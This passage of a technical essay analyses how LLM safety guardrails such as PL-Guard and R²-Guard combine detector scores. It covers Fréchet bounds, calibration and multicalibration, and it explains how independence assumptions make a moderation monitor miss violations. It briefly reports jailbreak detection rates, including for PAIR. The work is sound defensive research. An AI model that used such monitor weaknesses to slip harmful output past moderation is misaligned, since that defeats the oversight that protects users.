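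The results also provide little evidence about whether the rule probabilities are correct. Chatterji and colleagues didn't test the calibration of the scores for single propositions or of ProbLog's output, and they leave methods such as temperature scaling to future work. A threshold of 0.5 can separate good responses from bad ones even if a rule probability of 0.54 doesn't correspond to a 54% chance of a violation. The results also don't show much about how well the system combines scores, because most of the improvement needed very little combining. A minimal policy, with four propositions and a single rule for unsafe compliance, reduced unsafe compliance to 2.0%. The version with 16 propositions reduced it to 0.5%, and one with 24 did no better.

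One of the published failures shows how errors in the scores can matter more than dependence. A user asked how to obtain another person's official record, which XSTest counts as unsafe. The model gave 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the response gives harmful instructions". Their product is 0.006, so PL-Guard kept the draft. No other assumption about dependence would have changed this, since a conjunction can't be more likely than its less likely part, and 0.060 is also far below the threshold. Chatterji and colleagues locate the problem in the propositions and their scores, and suggest adding propositions about third-party records and user authorisation. (They also concede that the response, which pointed the user to the appropriate government office, was arguably safe.)

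### Many weak rules

PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule for unsafe compliance, although ProbLog can also compute the probability that at least one such rule holds. Chatterji and colleagues explain that a more detailed policy has more rules, so many weak probabilities could add up to a high total "even when no individual policy rule is strongly supported".

Take a policy of 24 rules, each with a probability of 0.03 for a certain message. The probability that the message breaks at least one of them depends on how the violations overlap:

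| Dependence between violations | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| Nested, so that they all occur together | 0.03 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.97²⁴ = 0.52 |
| Mutually exclusive | 24 × 0.03 = 0.72 |

If the system assumes independence, it would block a message that scores low on every rule. This is the right decision if the 24 scores are accurate and the violations really are independent, because about half of such messages break at least one rule. With the strongest-rule method, the combined probability would be 0.03, the lowest value consistent with the scores, and the system would send all of these messages.

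There are two good reasons to distrust the 0.52, though. First, violations tend to occur together, since a response that explains how to build a bomb probably breaks the rules on weapons, explosives and general wrongdoing at once. Second, an uncalibrated detector may give 0.03 to almost every innocent message. If the true chance is 0.001 for each rule, the total is at most 0.024, and the other 0.5 is accumulated calibration error. Multiplying many terms near 1 magnifies these small errors, while taking the maximum doesn't.

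PL-Guard multiplies the probabilities of the conditions within each rule, then takes the maximum across rules. When a rule's conditions are positively dependent, the product is too low. The probability that at least one rule is violated is also at least as high as the maximum, so both steps then favour underestimates, which makes missed violations more likely. A lower threshold could compensate, but choosing one requires labelled cases.

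### R²-Guard

Existing moderation models scored categories of harm such as "self-harm" and "self-harm instructions" separately, although the second implies the first. *R²-Guard* builds such connections into the calculation with a Markov logic network, which is a set of logical rules with a weight for each rule. A combination of categories that breaks a rule becomes less likely but not impossible.

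Like ProbLog, R²-Guard first multiplies the detectors' scores to get a probability for each world. One of the propositions is "unsafe" itself, which has its own detector score. R²-Guard then multiplies each world's probability by e^w for every rule of weight w that the world satisfies. Finally, it divides the total for the worlds where "unsafe" is true by the total for all worlds.

This example uses made-up scores of 0.4 for "self-harm" and 0.5 for "unsafe". Its one rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", has weight 2, which gives a factor of e², or about 7.4.

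| World | Product of scores | After applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, unsafe | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Self-harm, safe | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| No self-harm, unsafe | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| No self-harm, safe | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The rule has almost eliminated the second world, self-harm content in a safe prompt, and has made the third no less likely. It has also changed both original probabilities. "Unsafe" has risen from 0.5 to 0.60, and "self-harm" has fallen from 0.4 to 0.27. If the detectors were calibrated, neither should have changed. Giving 0.4 to "self-harm, unsafe", 0.1 to "no self-harm, unsafe" and 0.5 to the last world would satisfy the rule perfectly and keep both scores. So this method can turn correct scores into an incorrect probability, even when the rule is true.

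The weights might correct for this if they came from enough representative labelled data. But one of R²-Guard's two training methods uses simulated data. This method draws random category scores, discards combinations that contradict the rules, and labels an example "unsafe" if any score exceeds 0.5. These labels contain no information about how often real prompts are unsafe. In the paper's comparison, weights from simulated data performed about as well as weights from real data. This is useful for ranking prompts, but it is not evidence of calibration.

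R²-Guard ranked prompts well. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the ranking, averaged 0.869 on six benchmarks, compared with 0.816 for the highest category score from the same underlying models. It also flagged more jailbreaks, which are harmful prompts altered to get past safety measures, averaging 99% across six sets at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 75% for the highest score. The rates were nearly equal for PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt (58% and 56%). All the prompts in the jailbreak test were harmful, so a system could do well on it just by raising every score.

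None of these experiments tested whether the output is accurate as a probability. In the paper's illustration, the network raises the score of an unsafe prompt from 0.48 to 0.63. That moves it to the correct side of 0.5, but nobody checked whether 63% of the prompts with that score are unsafe.

### Training under assumed independence

So far the detectors have been fixed. Assuming independence can cause further problems when developers train the detectors through the rule, using only whether the rule was satisfied as feedback. Van Krieken and colleagues' 2024 paper examines these problems and illustrates them with a traffic light that is never red and green at once.

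Suppose a network outputs separate probabilities r for "red is on" and g for "green is on", and the constraint is that they are not both on. Under independence, the constraint holds with probability 1 − r × g. Training pushes this towards 1, which requires r or g to be 0, so the network gives one particular light a probability of 0, although the constraint gives no reason to prefer either. The network can't represent uncertainty about which one of the two lights is on, because r = g = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.25 to both being on. Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that a model that assumes independence can satisfy a constraint with certainty only if the facts it has fixed at 0 or 1 already guarantee the constraint.

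Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the training data instead. They point out that the 2024 analysis uses only examples that satisfy the constraint, whereas the standard method also uses examples that violate it. They repeated the traffic-light task with pictures of handwritten digits, where 1 meant "on" and 0 meant "off", and included violations. Two independent networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. A single network with one output for each of the four worlds, which does not assume independence, did worse and gave the same answer for every picture that satisfied the constraint. The independent networks failed too when the researchers removed the violations from the training data.

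*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) replies that this task is unusually easy, because a violation of the traffic-light constraint reveals that both digits are 1. The paper instead uses a task in which the network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and is told only whether they differ. These answers never reveal the digits, since swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves every answer the same. All 20 training runs learned to detect whether the digits differed, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, with high confidence.

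A network that reflected the uncertainty about which reading is right would give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1. If the digits are treated as independent, the probability that they differ is then only 0.5, so the network would fail the task it was trained on. A joint model can assign 0.5 to (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0), which makes it certain that the digits differ while leaving the value of each one uncertain.

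Dropping the independence assumption wasn't enough, though. The calibration error for the digits was 55% on average for the independent model and still 45% for a joint model with the usual training objective. Changing the objective to reward equal probabilities for all readings consistent with the answer reduced the error to 7%. Some of that improvement is built in, since the new objective rewards the kind of uncertainty that is appropriate here.

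The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Networks that treat the underlying facts as independent can learn well when the examples determine those facts, but become overconfident when several interpretations fit the examples. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also argue that languages like ProbLog can express any dependence. The 2025 reply accepts this but adds that doing so requires extra base facts, which the programs in shared benchmarks usually lack.

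Developers of safety systems can avoid the training problem by labelling each proposition directly, but multiplying separate scores still ignores how the propositions depend on each other. Suppose a message contains a sixteen-digit string that is certainly either a card number or an account number, and the policy forbids sending either. Two calibrated detectors might each give 0.5. The message certainly breaks the policy, but multiplication gives a probability of 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, so a system that blocks at 0.8 would send it.

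## Intervals that assume nothing about dependence

If we don't know how the presence of personal data and an unverified recipient depend on each other, we can still bound the probability of a violation. For scores of 0.7 and 0.4, it lies between 0.1 and 0.4. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, and a short proof shows that no method can narrow them using only the two scores.

### The proof

Write a and b for the probabilities of A and B, and x for the probability of both. The four cells of the two-by-two table are then:

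- A and B: x
- A but not B: a − x
- B but not A: b − x
- neither: 1 − a − b + x

A probability can't be negative. The two middle cells therefore require x ≤ a and x ≤ b, and the other two require x ≥ 0 and x ≥ a + b − 1. Together, these conditions give:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

The argument also works backwards. Any x in this range makes all four cells non-negative, and the cells always sum to 1, so a set of messages with exactly that table is possible. This makes the bounds sharp: any narrower interval would leave out something that could be true. In the running example, the two extremes look like this for a hundred messages:

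| | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, unverified | 10 | 40 |
| Personal data, verified | 60 | 30 |
| No personal data, unverified | 30 | 0 |
| No personal data, verified | 0 | 30 |

Since P(A or B) = a + b − x, the bounds for "or" follow immediately:

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

The same two columns attain these bounds, with 100 messages satisfying "A or B" in the first and 70 in the second.

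Both intervals have the same width, which is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. This is the distance from the more decisive score to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The width is 0.3 here and cannot exceed 0.5. If one detector outputs 0.98 or 0.02, the interval is at most 0.02 wide whatever the other detector outputs, so dependence matters most when both detectors are unsure.

For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the bounds are:

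- all of them: from max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) to the smallest p
- at least one: from the largest p to min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The upper bound for "at least one" holds because adding the probabilities counts every overlap more than once. Applying this bound to the failures of the n conditions gives the lower bound for "all". The other two bounds hold because "all" can't be more likely than any single event, and "at least one" can't be less likely. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) shows that for "all", too, every value between the bounds can occur.

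### From Boole to linear programming

George Boole gave these limits in 1854. He credited the lower limit for "and" to Augustus De Morgan, whose example was that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, then some have both. Boole also had rules for longer formulas, but he knew that they didn't always give the narrowest limits, and he sketched an algebraic method that would. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) credits Fréchet's *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) with showing that Boole's limits for "at least one" are the narrowest possible. In 1965, Theodore Hailperin showed how to find the narrowest limits for any formula with a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a sum subject to linear equations and inequalities.

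Hailperin's method starts from the possible worlds that ProbLog uses, of which there are 2^m for m propositions. ProbLog gets each world's probability by multiplying. Hailperin leaves these probabilities unknown and requires only that they agree with the scores. For the running example, let w₁ be the probability of "A and B", w₂ of "A and not B", w₃ of "B and not A", and w₄ of "neither". The constraints are:

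- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1
- w₁ + w₂ = 0.7 (the score for A)
- w₁ + w₃ = 0.4 (the score for B)
- none of the four is negative

Minimising w₁ under these constraints gives 0.1, and maximising it gives 0.4. For another formula, we keep the constraints and replace w₁ with the summed probabilities of the worlds where that formula holds. Every value between the minimum and the maximum is also possible, because if two sets of world probabilities fit the scores, so does any mixture of them.

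The known probabilities can belong to formulas as well as single propositions. *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019) gives an example in which A has probability 0.9, "A implies B" has 0.8 and "B implies C" has 0.4. The programme then puts the probability of C between 0.1 and 0.4, although C has no score of its own.

The programme is useful for policies because it accepts logical facts as constraints. The sixteen-digit string is certainly either a card number or an account number, and each has a score of 0.5. The Fréchet bounds for "or" give 0.5 to 1. If we also set the probability of the world "neither" to zero, the programme gives exactly 1, whereas multiplication gave 0.75. Such constraints can also expose bad scores. If "contains a passport number" has a score of 0.5 and "contains personal data" has 0.4, no world probabilities fit both scores and the fact that the first implies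 the second, so at least one score must be wrong.

The drawback is that the number of worlds doubles with each added proposition. PL-Guard's 16 propositions give 65,536 unknowns but only 17 equations, which an ordinary solver can handle. Thirty propositions would give about a billion unknowns. Column generation, which adds worlds to the calculation only as needed, often helps with larger problems, but no known method is fast in every case. Kaski and colleagues prove that even for plain "at least one", finding the narrowest interval is NP-hard once the known probabilities include those of some pairs.

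### One connective at a time

There is a tempting shortcut. We could compute an interval for each "and", then combine those intervals with the bounds for "or", and never list any worlds. For the split rule "(A and B) or (A and not B)", this gives:

- "A and B", from 0.7 and 0.4: 0.1 to 0.4
- "A and not B", from 0.7 and 0.6: 0.3 to 0.6
- the whole formula: from max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3 to min(1, 0.4 + 0.6) = 1

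The linear programme gives exactly 0.7, since the formula holds in the worlds w₁ and w₂ and the score for A fixes their sum.

The interval from 0.3 to 1 contains the correct value, 0.7, and in that respect it is better than the three fuzzy values, but it is far wider than necessary. Its lower end would require one clause to imply the other, but the two are mutually exclusive. Its upper end would require both clauses to reach their maximum probabilities at once, but those probabilities must add up to 0.7.

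The shortcut gives the true range if each proposition appears only once in the formula and the scores are all we know. Parts with no proposition in common can then overlap in any way their probabilities allow, as the Fréchet bounds assume. Rewriting a formula to remove repeated propositions can therefore narrow the interval. Four of PL-Guard's rules combine "the response gives steps" with four different kinds of request. If all five propositions score 0.5, the shortcut gives 0 to 1 for "at least one of these rules holds". If we write the same policy as "the response gives steps, and the request is of at least one of these kinds", the shortcut gives 0 to 0.5, which is the true range.

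Some rules, such as "at least two of these three warning signs", can't be rewritten in this way. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) gives exact formulas for the bounds on all rules of the form "at least k of n". Suppose the three signs have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that they appear 90 times in a hundred messages. Each message that meets the rule contains at least two of these appearances, so at most 45 messages can meet it, and by Salako's formula, this maximum is attainable. (The formula also covers cases where one sign is much more common than the others, which can make the maximum lower than this count suggests.) The minimum is 0, because the 90 appearances could be in 90 different messages. Working through the three pairs one connective at a time would give an upper bound of 0.7 instead of 0.45.

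### Long rules

Even the narrowest possible interval can be too wide to use. This is what happens to a rule that requires several conditions, each with a probability of 0.8:

| Number of conditions | Interval for "all hold" | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.33 |

In this example, five conditions each fail in 20 of 100 messages. If no two conditions fail in the same message, the failures cover all 100 messages, and no message meets every condition. If all five fail in the same 20 messages, the other 80 meet every condition.

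In general, the lower bound is zero when the scores add up to n − 1 or less, that is, when they average at most 1 − 1/n. With ten conditions, the average has to be above 0.9 for the bound to be above zero. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) met this problem in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* when they tried to certify chains of AI agents in which every agent has to do its part correctly. For four agents that are each 75% reliable, they call the chain's guaranteed reliability "right and useless" because it is exactly zero.

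Bhardwaj and colleagues care most about the low end because they want to guarantee that everything holds. A low end of zero is less of a problem for a rule that a message breaks only when all the conditions hold. The scores alone then can't justify confidence that the message breaks the rule, but they can still show that it probably doesn't, because the upper end is the lowest single score and adding conditions never raises it. If four conditions score 0.8 and the fifth scores 0.01, the violation probability is at most 0.01.

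If breaking any one rule violates the policy, the upper end of the interval rises as rules are added. The 24 rules with a probability of 0.03 each gave an interval from 0.03 to 0.72. Each added rule makes it harder to show that a message is safe, even if the rule has nothing to do with the message and its detector outputs only a small number.

### Acting on an interval

A system has to send the message, block it or pass it to a person. Suppose it should block whenever the violation probability is above some threshold. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, dependence doesn't affect the decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the system should send the message in the running example, because the interval's upper end is 0.4. PL-Guard's two scores for the balloon question give an interval of 0.488 to 0.621, which straddles the threshold.

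When the interval contains the threshold, the system can act on the upper end and block the message. As with a single calibrated detector, the share of violations among the messages sent then can't exceed the threshold, however the facts depend on each other. As before, this assumes that the scores are correct among messages with the same pair of scores. The drawback is unnecessary blocking, which can be severe for policies with many rules.

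Whether that price is worth paying depends on the costs. Suppose that sending a violation costs twice as much as blocking a harmless message, so that blocking is right when the violation probability is above one third. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 straddles this threshold. For a hundred messages with these scores, counting a needless block as one unit, the costs at the two extremes are:

| | If 10 are violations | If 40 are violations |
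|---|---|---|
| Send them all | 20 | 80 |
| Block them all | 90 | 60 |

A system that acts on the upper end would block these messages. But blocking them can cost up to 70 units more than sending them, whereas sending them can cost at most 20 units more than blocking them. An operator who wants to minimize the largest avoidable loss should therefore send them. With costs of this kind, minimizing that loss always means comparing the midpoint of the interval, here 0.25, with the threshold.

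The remaining option is to escalate the message to a human reviewer. In this example, if reviewers make no mistakes and cost less than 0.2 units per message, escalation is cheaper than both alternatives wherever the true probability lies in the interval, because a hundred reviews cost less than 20 units, the lowest figure in the table. Escalating only the messages whose intervals straddle the threshold sends reviewers the cases where knowing the dependence could change the decision. If too many messages qualify, the operator needs either detectors whose scores are closer to 0 or 1, or data on how often the facts occur together.

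A system that assumes independence does not identify these cases. The same problem arises in other kinds of risk analysis. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) uses linear programmes to find the range of outcomes when the dependence between a model's inputs is unknown. In an illustrative decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

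### Choosing one number

Many systems still need a single number, for example to rank messages or pass to other software. In *The Optimal 'AND'*, Rohwer (2020) asks which number in the interval is the best guess when we know only a and b.

The best guess for x, the unknown probability of "A and B", depends on what we assume about x. Rohwer uses Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for representing ignorance, restricted to the Fréchet interval. It gives each possible x a weight proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), which favours values near 0 and 1. Rohwer then chooses the guess with the lowest expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true x, a measure of the information lost by using the guess in place of the truth. This guess is the average of x under these weights. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, it is about 0.238, compared with 0.28 for their product.

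Rohwer also averages the loss over all pairs of inputs, again using a prior meant to express ignorance. The optimal guess loses 0.0203, the product 0.0272 and the minimum 0.0691. So if we accept the assumptions, multiplying costs about a third more than the best possible guess, and taking the minimum costs more than three times as much. (The paper also lists a loss of 0.5183 for the Łukasiewicz "and". By its own formula this should be infinite, because the Łukasiewicz "and" gives exactly 0 to many pairs whose true value may be positive. The printed figure presumably reflects a limit in the numerical calculation.)

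But 0.238 need not be calibrated. It is a prior-weighted average over hypothetical cases, whereas calibration concerns the messages that one particular agent sends. Rohwer's formula returns 0.238 whether that agent produces the first example table (15% violations) or the second (35%), and observing more messages would not change the result. The guess would be right on average across many deployments if their dependence varied according to the prior, but nobody has shown that it does.

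Other ways of expressing ignorance give different numbers. Treating all values in the interval as equally likely gives 0.25. The principle of maximum entropy, which spreads the probability over the four worlds as evenly as the scores allow, gives their product, 0.28. The two scores give no reason to prefer one of these numbers over the others.

Rohwer's guesses can also contradict each other. The formula gives about 0.448 for "A and not B" and 0.238 for "A and B". These add up to about 0.69, although they must add up to 0.7. For rules with more conditions, one could apply the formula repeatedly, adding one condition at a time, but Rohwer sees no good reason to expect the same result as from finding the best guess for all the conditions together.

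A best guess of this kind is reasonable when a system needs a single number and errors in either direction are tolerable. Storing the interval with it is safer, because a reader can't tell from 0.238 alone whether the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 or only from 0.23 to 0.25.

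## When separately calibrated scores mislead about a single case

The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 assumes that both scores are correct among messages with this particular pair of scores, which is more than ordinary calibration guarantees. For A's detector, the two properties are:

- calibrated: P(A | A's score) = A's score
- jointly calibrated: P(A | all the scores) = A's score

Fuzzy logic, multiplication and Fréchet intervals all need joint calibration, for every detector in the rule, if a system applies them to one message at a time. (Fuzzy logic and multiplication also need the right dependence between A and B.)

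A jointly calibrated detector is always calibrated, but a calibrated detector may not be jointly calibrated. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) studies the stronger property for several forecasters of a single event. If two such forecasters are both jointly calibrated, each forecast equals the probability of the event given both forecasts, so the two forecasts must be the same. Jointly calibrated detectors of different propositions can still output different scores, such as 0.7 and 0.4.

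### A constant detector and a perfect one

Suppose a fault makes a customer-service agent include personal data exactly when the recipient is unverified, which is the case for half of its messages. A and B are then true of the same messages. A's detector outputs 0.5 every time, and B's detector is perfect. Both are calibrated. For a hundred messages, the methods give:

| | Unverified recipient | Verified recipient |
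|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 | 50 |
| A's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's score | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel "and" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz "and" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fréchet interval | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0 |
| True violation probability | 1 | 0 |

When B's detector outputs 1, all 50 messages break the rule, but every method gives a probability of 0.5. The Fréchet interval has shrunk to a single point, which suggests that there is nothing more to learn about dependence. A's score of 0.5 is correct only as an average over the two columns. B's score also carries information about A here, but the methods use it only for B.

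The errors don't cancel out over many messages either. The upper bound is 0.5 for half of the messages and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.25, but half of the messages are violations. An operator who added up the upper bounds for 100 messages would expect at most 25 violations, when there are actually 50.

Fréchet bounds on the base rates still hold. A and B each occur in half of all messages, so between 0 and 50% of messages break the rule, and the true figure is 50%. A calibrated detector's average score equals the base rate of its proposition, whatever the other detectors do, so we can safely average each detector's scores first and then apply the bounds. Applying the bounds to each message and then averaging can give a narrower interval, but that interval is justified only if the detectors are jointly calibrated. Averaging first gives bounds for the whole stream of messages, which don't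 help to decide which ones to block.

A milder version of this problem occurs in real data. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined scores for whether a language model's answer was correct, after calibrating the scores within each topic. Among computer-security answers scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. They then split these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning. The average score was about 76% in both groups, but only 50.0% of the answers were correct when the model had considered several, compared with 90.6% when it had not.

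### What calibration alone implies

Sometimes the pattern of scores reveals more than any single score. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated weather forecasters. Spread over 90 days, it looks like this:

| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster's chance of rain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second forecaster's chance of rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
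| Rainy days | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Calibration alone determines the bottom row. The second forecaster says 2/3 only on the first 30 days, so 20 of those days are rainy. The first forecaster says 1/3 on the first 60 days, so 20 of those 60 days are rainy, and all 20 fall within the first 30. It therefore never rains when both forecasters say 1/3. Averaging their forecasts would give 1/3 on those days.

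The same pair of forecasts can also mean opposite things. In another of their examples, both forecasters say 1/2 on a third of the days. On another third, the first says 1/2 and the second is certain, and on the remaining third they swap roles. If the certain forecasts are all "no rain", it must rain every time both say 1/2, so that it rains on half the days when each forecaster says 1/2. If the certain forecasts are all "rain", it never rains when both say 1/2. No fixed function of the two forecasts can be right in both situations.

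Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a linear programme, which needs no record of the weather. Let P(e) be the share of days with a particular combination of forecasts e, and let ρ(e) be the unknown fraction of those days on which it rains. For each forecaster and each value v that the forecaster uses, calibration requires:

Σ P(e) × ρ(e) = v × Σ P(e)

Both sums run over the combinations in which that forecaster reports v. Allowing for calibration error turns the equations into inequalities. These constraints, together with the requirement that every ρ(e) lies between 0 and 1, describe everything that calibration implies. The 90-day example has only one solution, but there are usually many. Guo and colleagues look for the decision rule with the highest worst-case average payoff across all the solutions. Finding this rule is also a linear programme, though the number of combinations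 can grow exponentially with the number of forecasters.

The guarantee may be no better than what a decision-maker would get by listening only to the better forecaster. In one of the paper's examples, where the second forecaster is the better one, both amounts are 23/14 per day, about 1.64. Someone who also knew the base rate and that the forecasters' information was independent given the outcome could get 5/3, about 1.67.

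Separate calibration constrains such a programme less when the rule involves two different propositions. Two rain forecasters constrain the same unknown frequencies, whereas A's detector constrains only how often A is true, and B's detector only how often B is. Suppose that messages with an A-score of 0.7 and a B-score of 0.4 make up at most 40% of all messages with that A-score and at most 40% of all messages with that B-score. Then all of these messages might break the rule, or none might, because the other messages with each score could bring the averages back to 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. Separate calibration therefore allows any violation probability from 0 to 1 for these messages, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 under joint calibration. Most pairs of scores are this rare when detectors output many different scores.

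### How often calibrated forecasts can contradict each other

Calibration does limit how often two forecasters of the same event can strongly disagree. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, prove that for any δ between 0 and 1/2, two calibrated forecasts differ by 1 − δ or more in at most a fraction 2δ/(1 + δ) of cases. With δ = 0.1, they can be at least 0.9 apart in at most 18% of cases. This bound is sharp, as eleven cases are enough to show:

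| Number of cases | First forecast | Second forecast | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes |

Suppose two forecasters assess the same 11 cases. Each assigns a probability of 0.1 to ten cases, and the event happens in one of those ten. Each assigns a probability of 1 to the remaining case, where the event also happens. Their forecasts differ by 0.9 in 2 of the 11 cases, which is exactly the limit.

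As δ approaches 1/2, the limit rises towards two thirds, and at 1/2 it jumps to 1 because the scores of the constant detector and the perfect one are exactly 0.5 apart in every case. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, also show that the average gap between two calibrated forecasts is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and so never more than 0.5. For an event that happens in 2% of cases, the average gap is at most 0.039.

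The more calibrated forecasters there are, the more often two of them can disagree strongly. *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) proves a formula for how often this can happen. By that formula, at least two of n forecasters can be 0.9 or more apart in up to n/11 of cases, which is about 45% of cases for five forecasters and every case for eleven.

These bounds provide a check for miscalibration that needs no labels. If two detectors of the same proposition give scores 0.9 apart in 30% of messages, at least one is miscalibrated. But detectors can pass this check without being jointly calibrated, and the bounds don't apply to detectors of different propositions.

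### What happens to a blocking threshold

A system that blocks messages based on the upper bound was guaranteed to keep violations among the messages it sends within the threshold. That guarantee also assumed joint calibration, and separate calibration gives a weaker one.

The eleven cases can again serve as messages, with the two forecasts as their scores and A and B true of the same messages. The upper bound on the probability of "A and B" is the lower of the two scores, which is 0.1 for every message. An operator who tolerates 10% violations would therefore send all eleven, but two of them (18%) would be violations.

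When a rule requires both A and B, violations make up at most a fraction 2τ of the messages sent, where τ is the threshold. Every message sent has a score at or below τ for A or for B. Of the messages with an A-score at or below τ, at most a fraction τ satisfy A, and so at most that fraction break the rule. The same holds for B. Neither group is larger than the set of messages sent, so adding the two gives the bound. With n conditions, the bound is nτ.

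When a policy forbids either of two things, A or B, the upper bound computed from calibrated scores can be too low for a particular message. Suppose A's detector outputs 0.1 for each of a hundred messages, while B's detector is perfect and outputs 1 for 90 of them and 0 for the other ten. If A is true only of those ten, A's detector is calibrated. The upper bound for "A or B" on each of the ten is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, so an operator who sends messages with a bound that low would send all ten, and every one would be a violation.

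### Detectors that use the same input

One remedy is for every detector to estimate the probability of its proposition from the same full input. If A's detector outputs the true probability of A given that input, B's score adds no information about A, because it depends only on information that A's detector has already used. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that such a predictor is calibrated within every possible group of cases.

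Access to the same input isn't enough, though, because the constant detector could receive the full message and still output 0.5. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues expect the true probabilities to be too complex to learn in most interesting settings. Nobody can check a detector against those probabilities directly either, because a label records only whether A was true.

An easier step in this direction is to give the detectors information they are known to lack. If B's detector reads the customer's verification record and A's reads only the message text, giving the record to A's detector would let it detect the agent's fault. Ruchkin and colleagues' confidence composition framework relies on independence conditions instead.

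### Recalibrating on all the scores

Developers can also correct the detectors' outputs without changing the detectors. They group labelled messages by the combination of all the detectors' scores, then replace A's score in each group with the observed frequency of A. In the example with the faulty agent, A's score would become 1 when B's detector outputs 1, and 0 when B's detector outputs 0. The corrected scores are jointly calibrated, apart from sampling error. Correcting A's scores requires labels for A and the outputs of all the detectors, but no labels for B.

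The difficulty is the number of combinations. Strähl and Ziegel simulated two forecasters, each of whom chose one of five probability ranges, which gives 25 combinations. The first forecaster's range always contained the true probability. They then applied a test that the first forecaster passes only if the observed frequency falls within the forecast range for every combination that occurs:

| Number of cases | Simulations in which the forecaster passes |
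|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.4% |

Some score combinations hardly ever occur, so their observed frequencies are often wrong by chance. Requiring accuracy on every combination is therefore a severe test, since one very rare combination is enough to fail it. A correction that works well on common combinations needs far fewer cases, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. PL-Guard's 16 propositions, with five score ranges each, would have about 153 billion.

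A regression that predicts A from all the scores needs much less data, because it applies patterns from common combinations of scores to rare ones. But its output is jointly calibrated only to the extent that the regression's form fits the data.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a compromise between checking each detector on its own and checking every combination of scores. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it to protect groups of people from inaccurate predictions that an overall average would hide. When combining detector scores, one can define the groups for A's detector by the other detectors' scores, for example cases where B's score is above 0.5 or cases where C's score is below 0.1.

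A simple version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. For every group and every value of A's score, compare the score with the observed frequency of A.
2. Find the mismatch with the largest value of (share of all cases) × (gap)².
3. Replace A's score with the observed frequency for those cases.
4. Repeat until the remaining calibration error in every group is small.

A detector's Brier error is the average squared difference between its score and the outcome (1 or 0). Each correction reduces this error by exactly the amount computed in step 2, so the process must end. The constant detector's Brier error starts at 0.25. Correcting the messages where B's detector outputs 1 removes 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, and correcting the others removes the remaining 0.125. If developers correct several detectors, they need to recheck the groups afterwards, because changing B's scores changes the groups for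 A.

Multicalibration needs more labelled data than ordinary calibration, but the amount grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching a calibration error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For ε = 0.05, these figures are 8,000 and 400, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Sorting messages into separate cells by their exact group memberships is simpler, but ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells, each needing its own data. With only two or three groups, this method may need less data than multicalibration.

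The guarantee is also weaker than joint calibration. A detector that is calibrated when B's score is high, and also when C's score is low, can still be miscalibrated when both are true. Developers can add that intersection as another group, but adding every intersection brings back the original problem.

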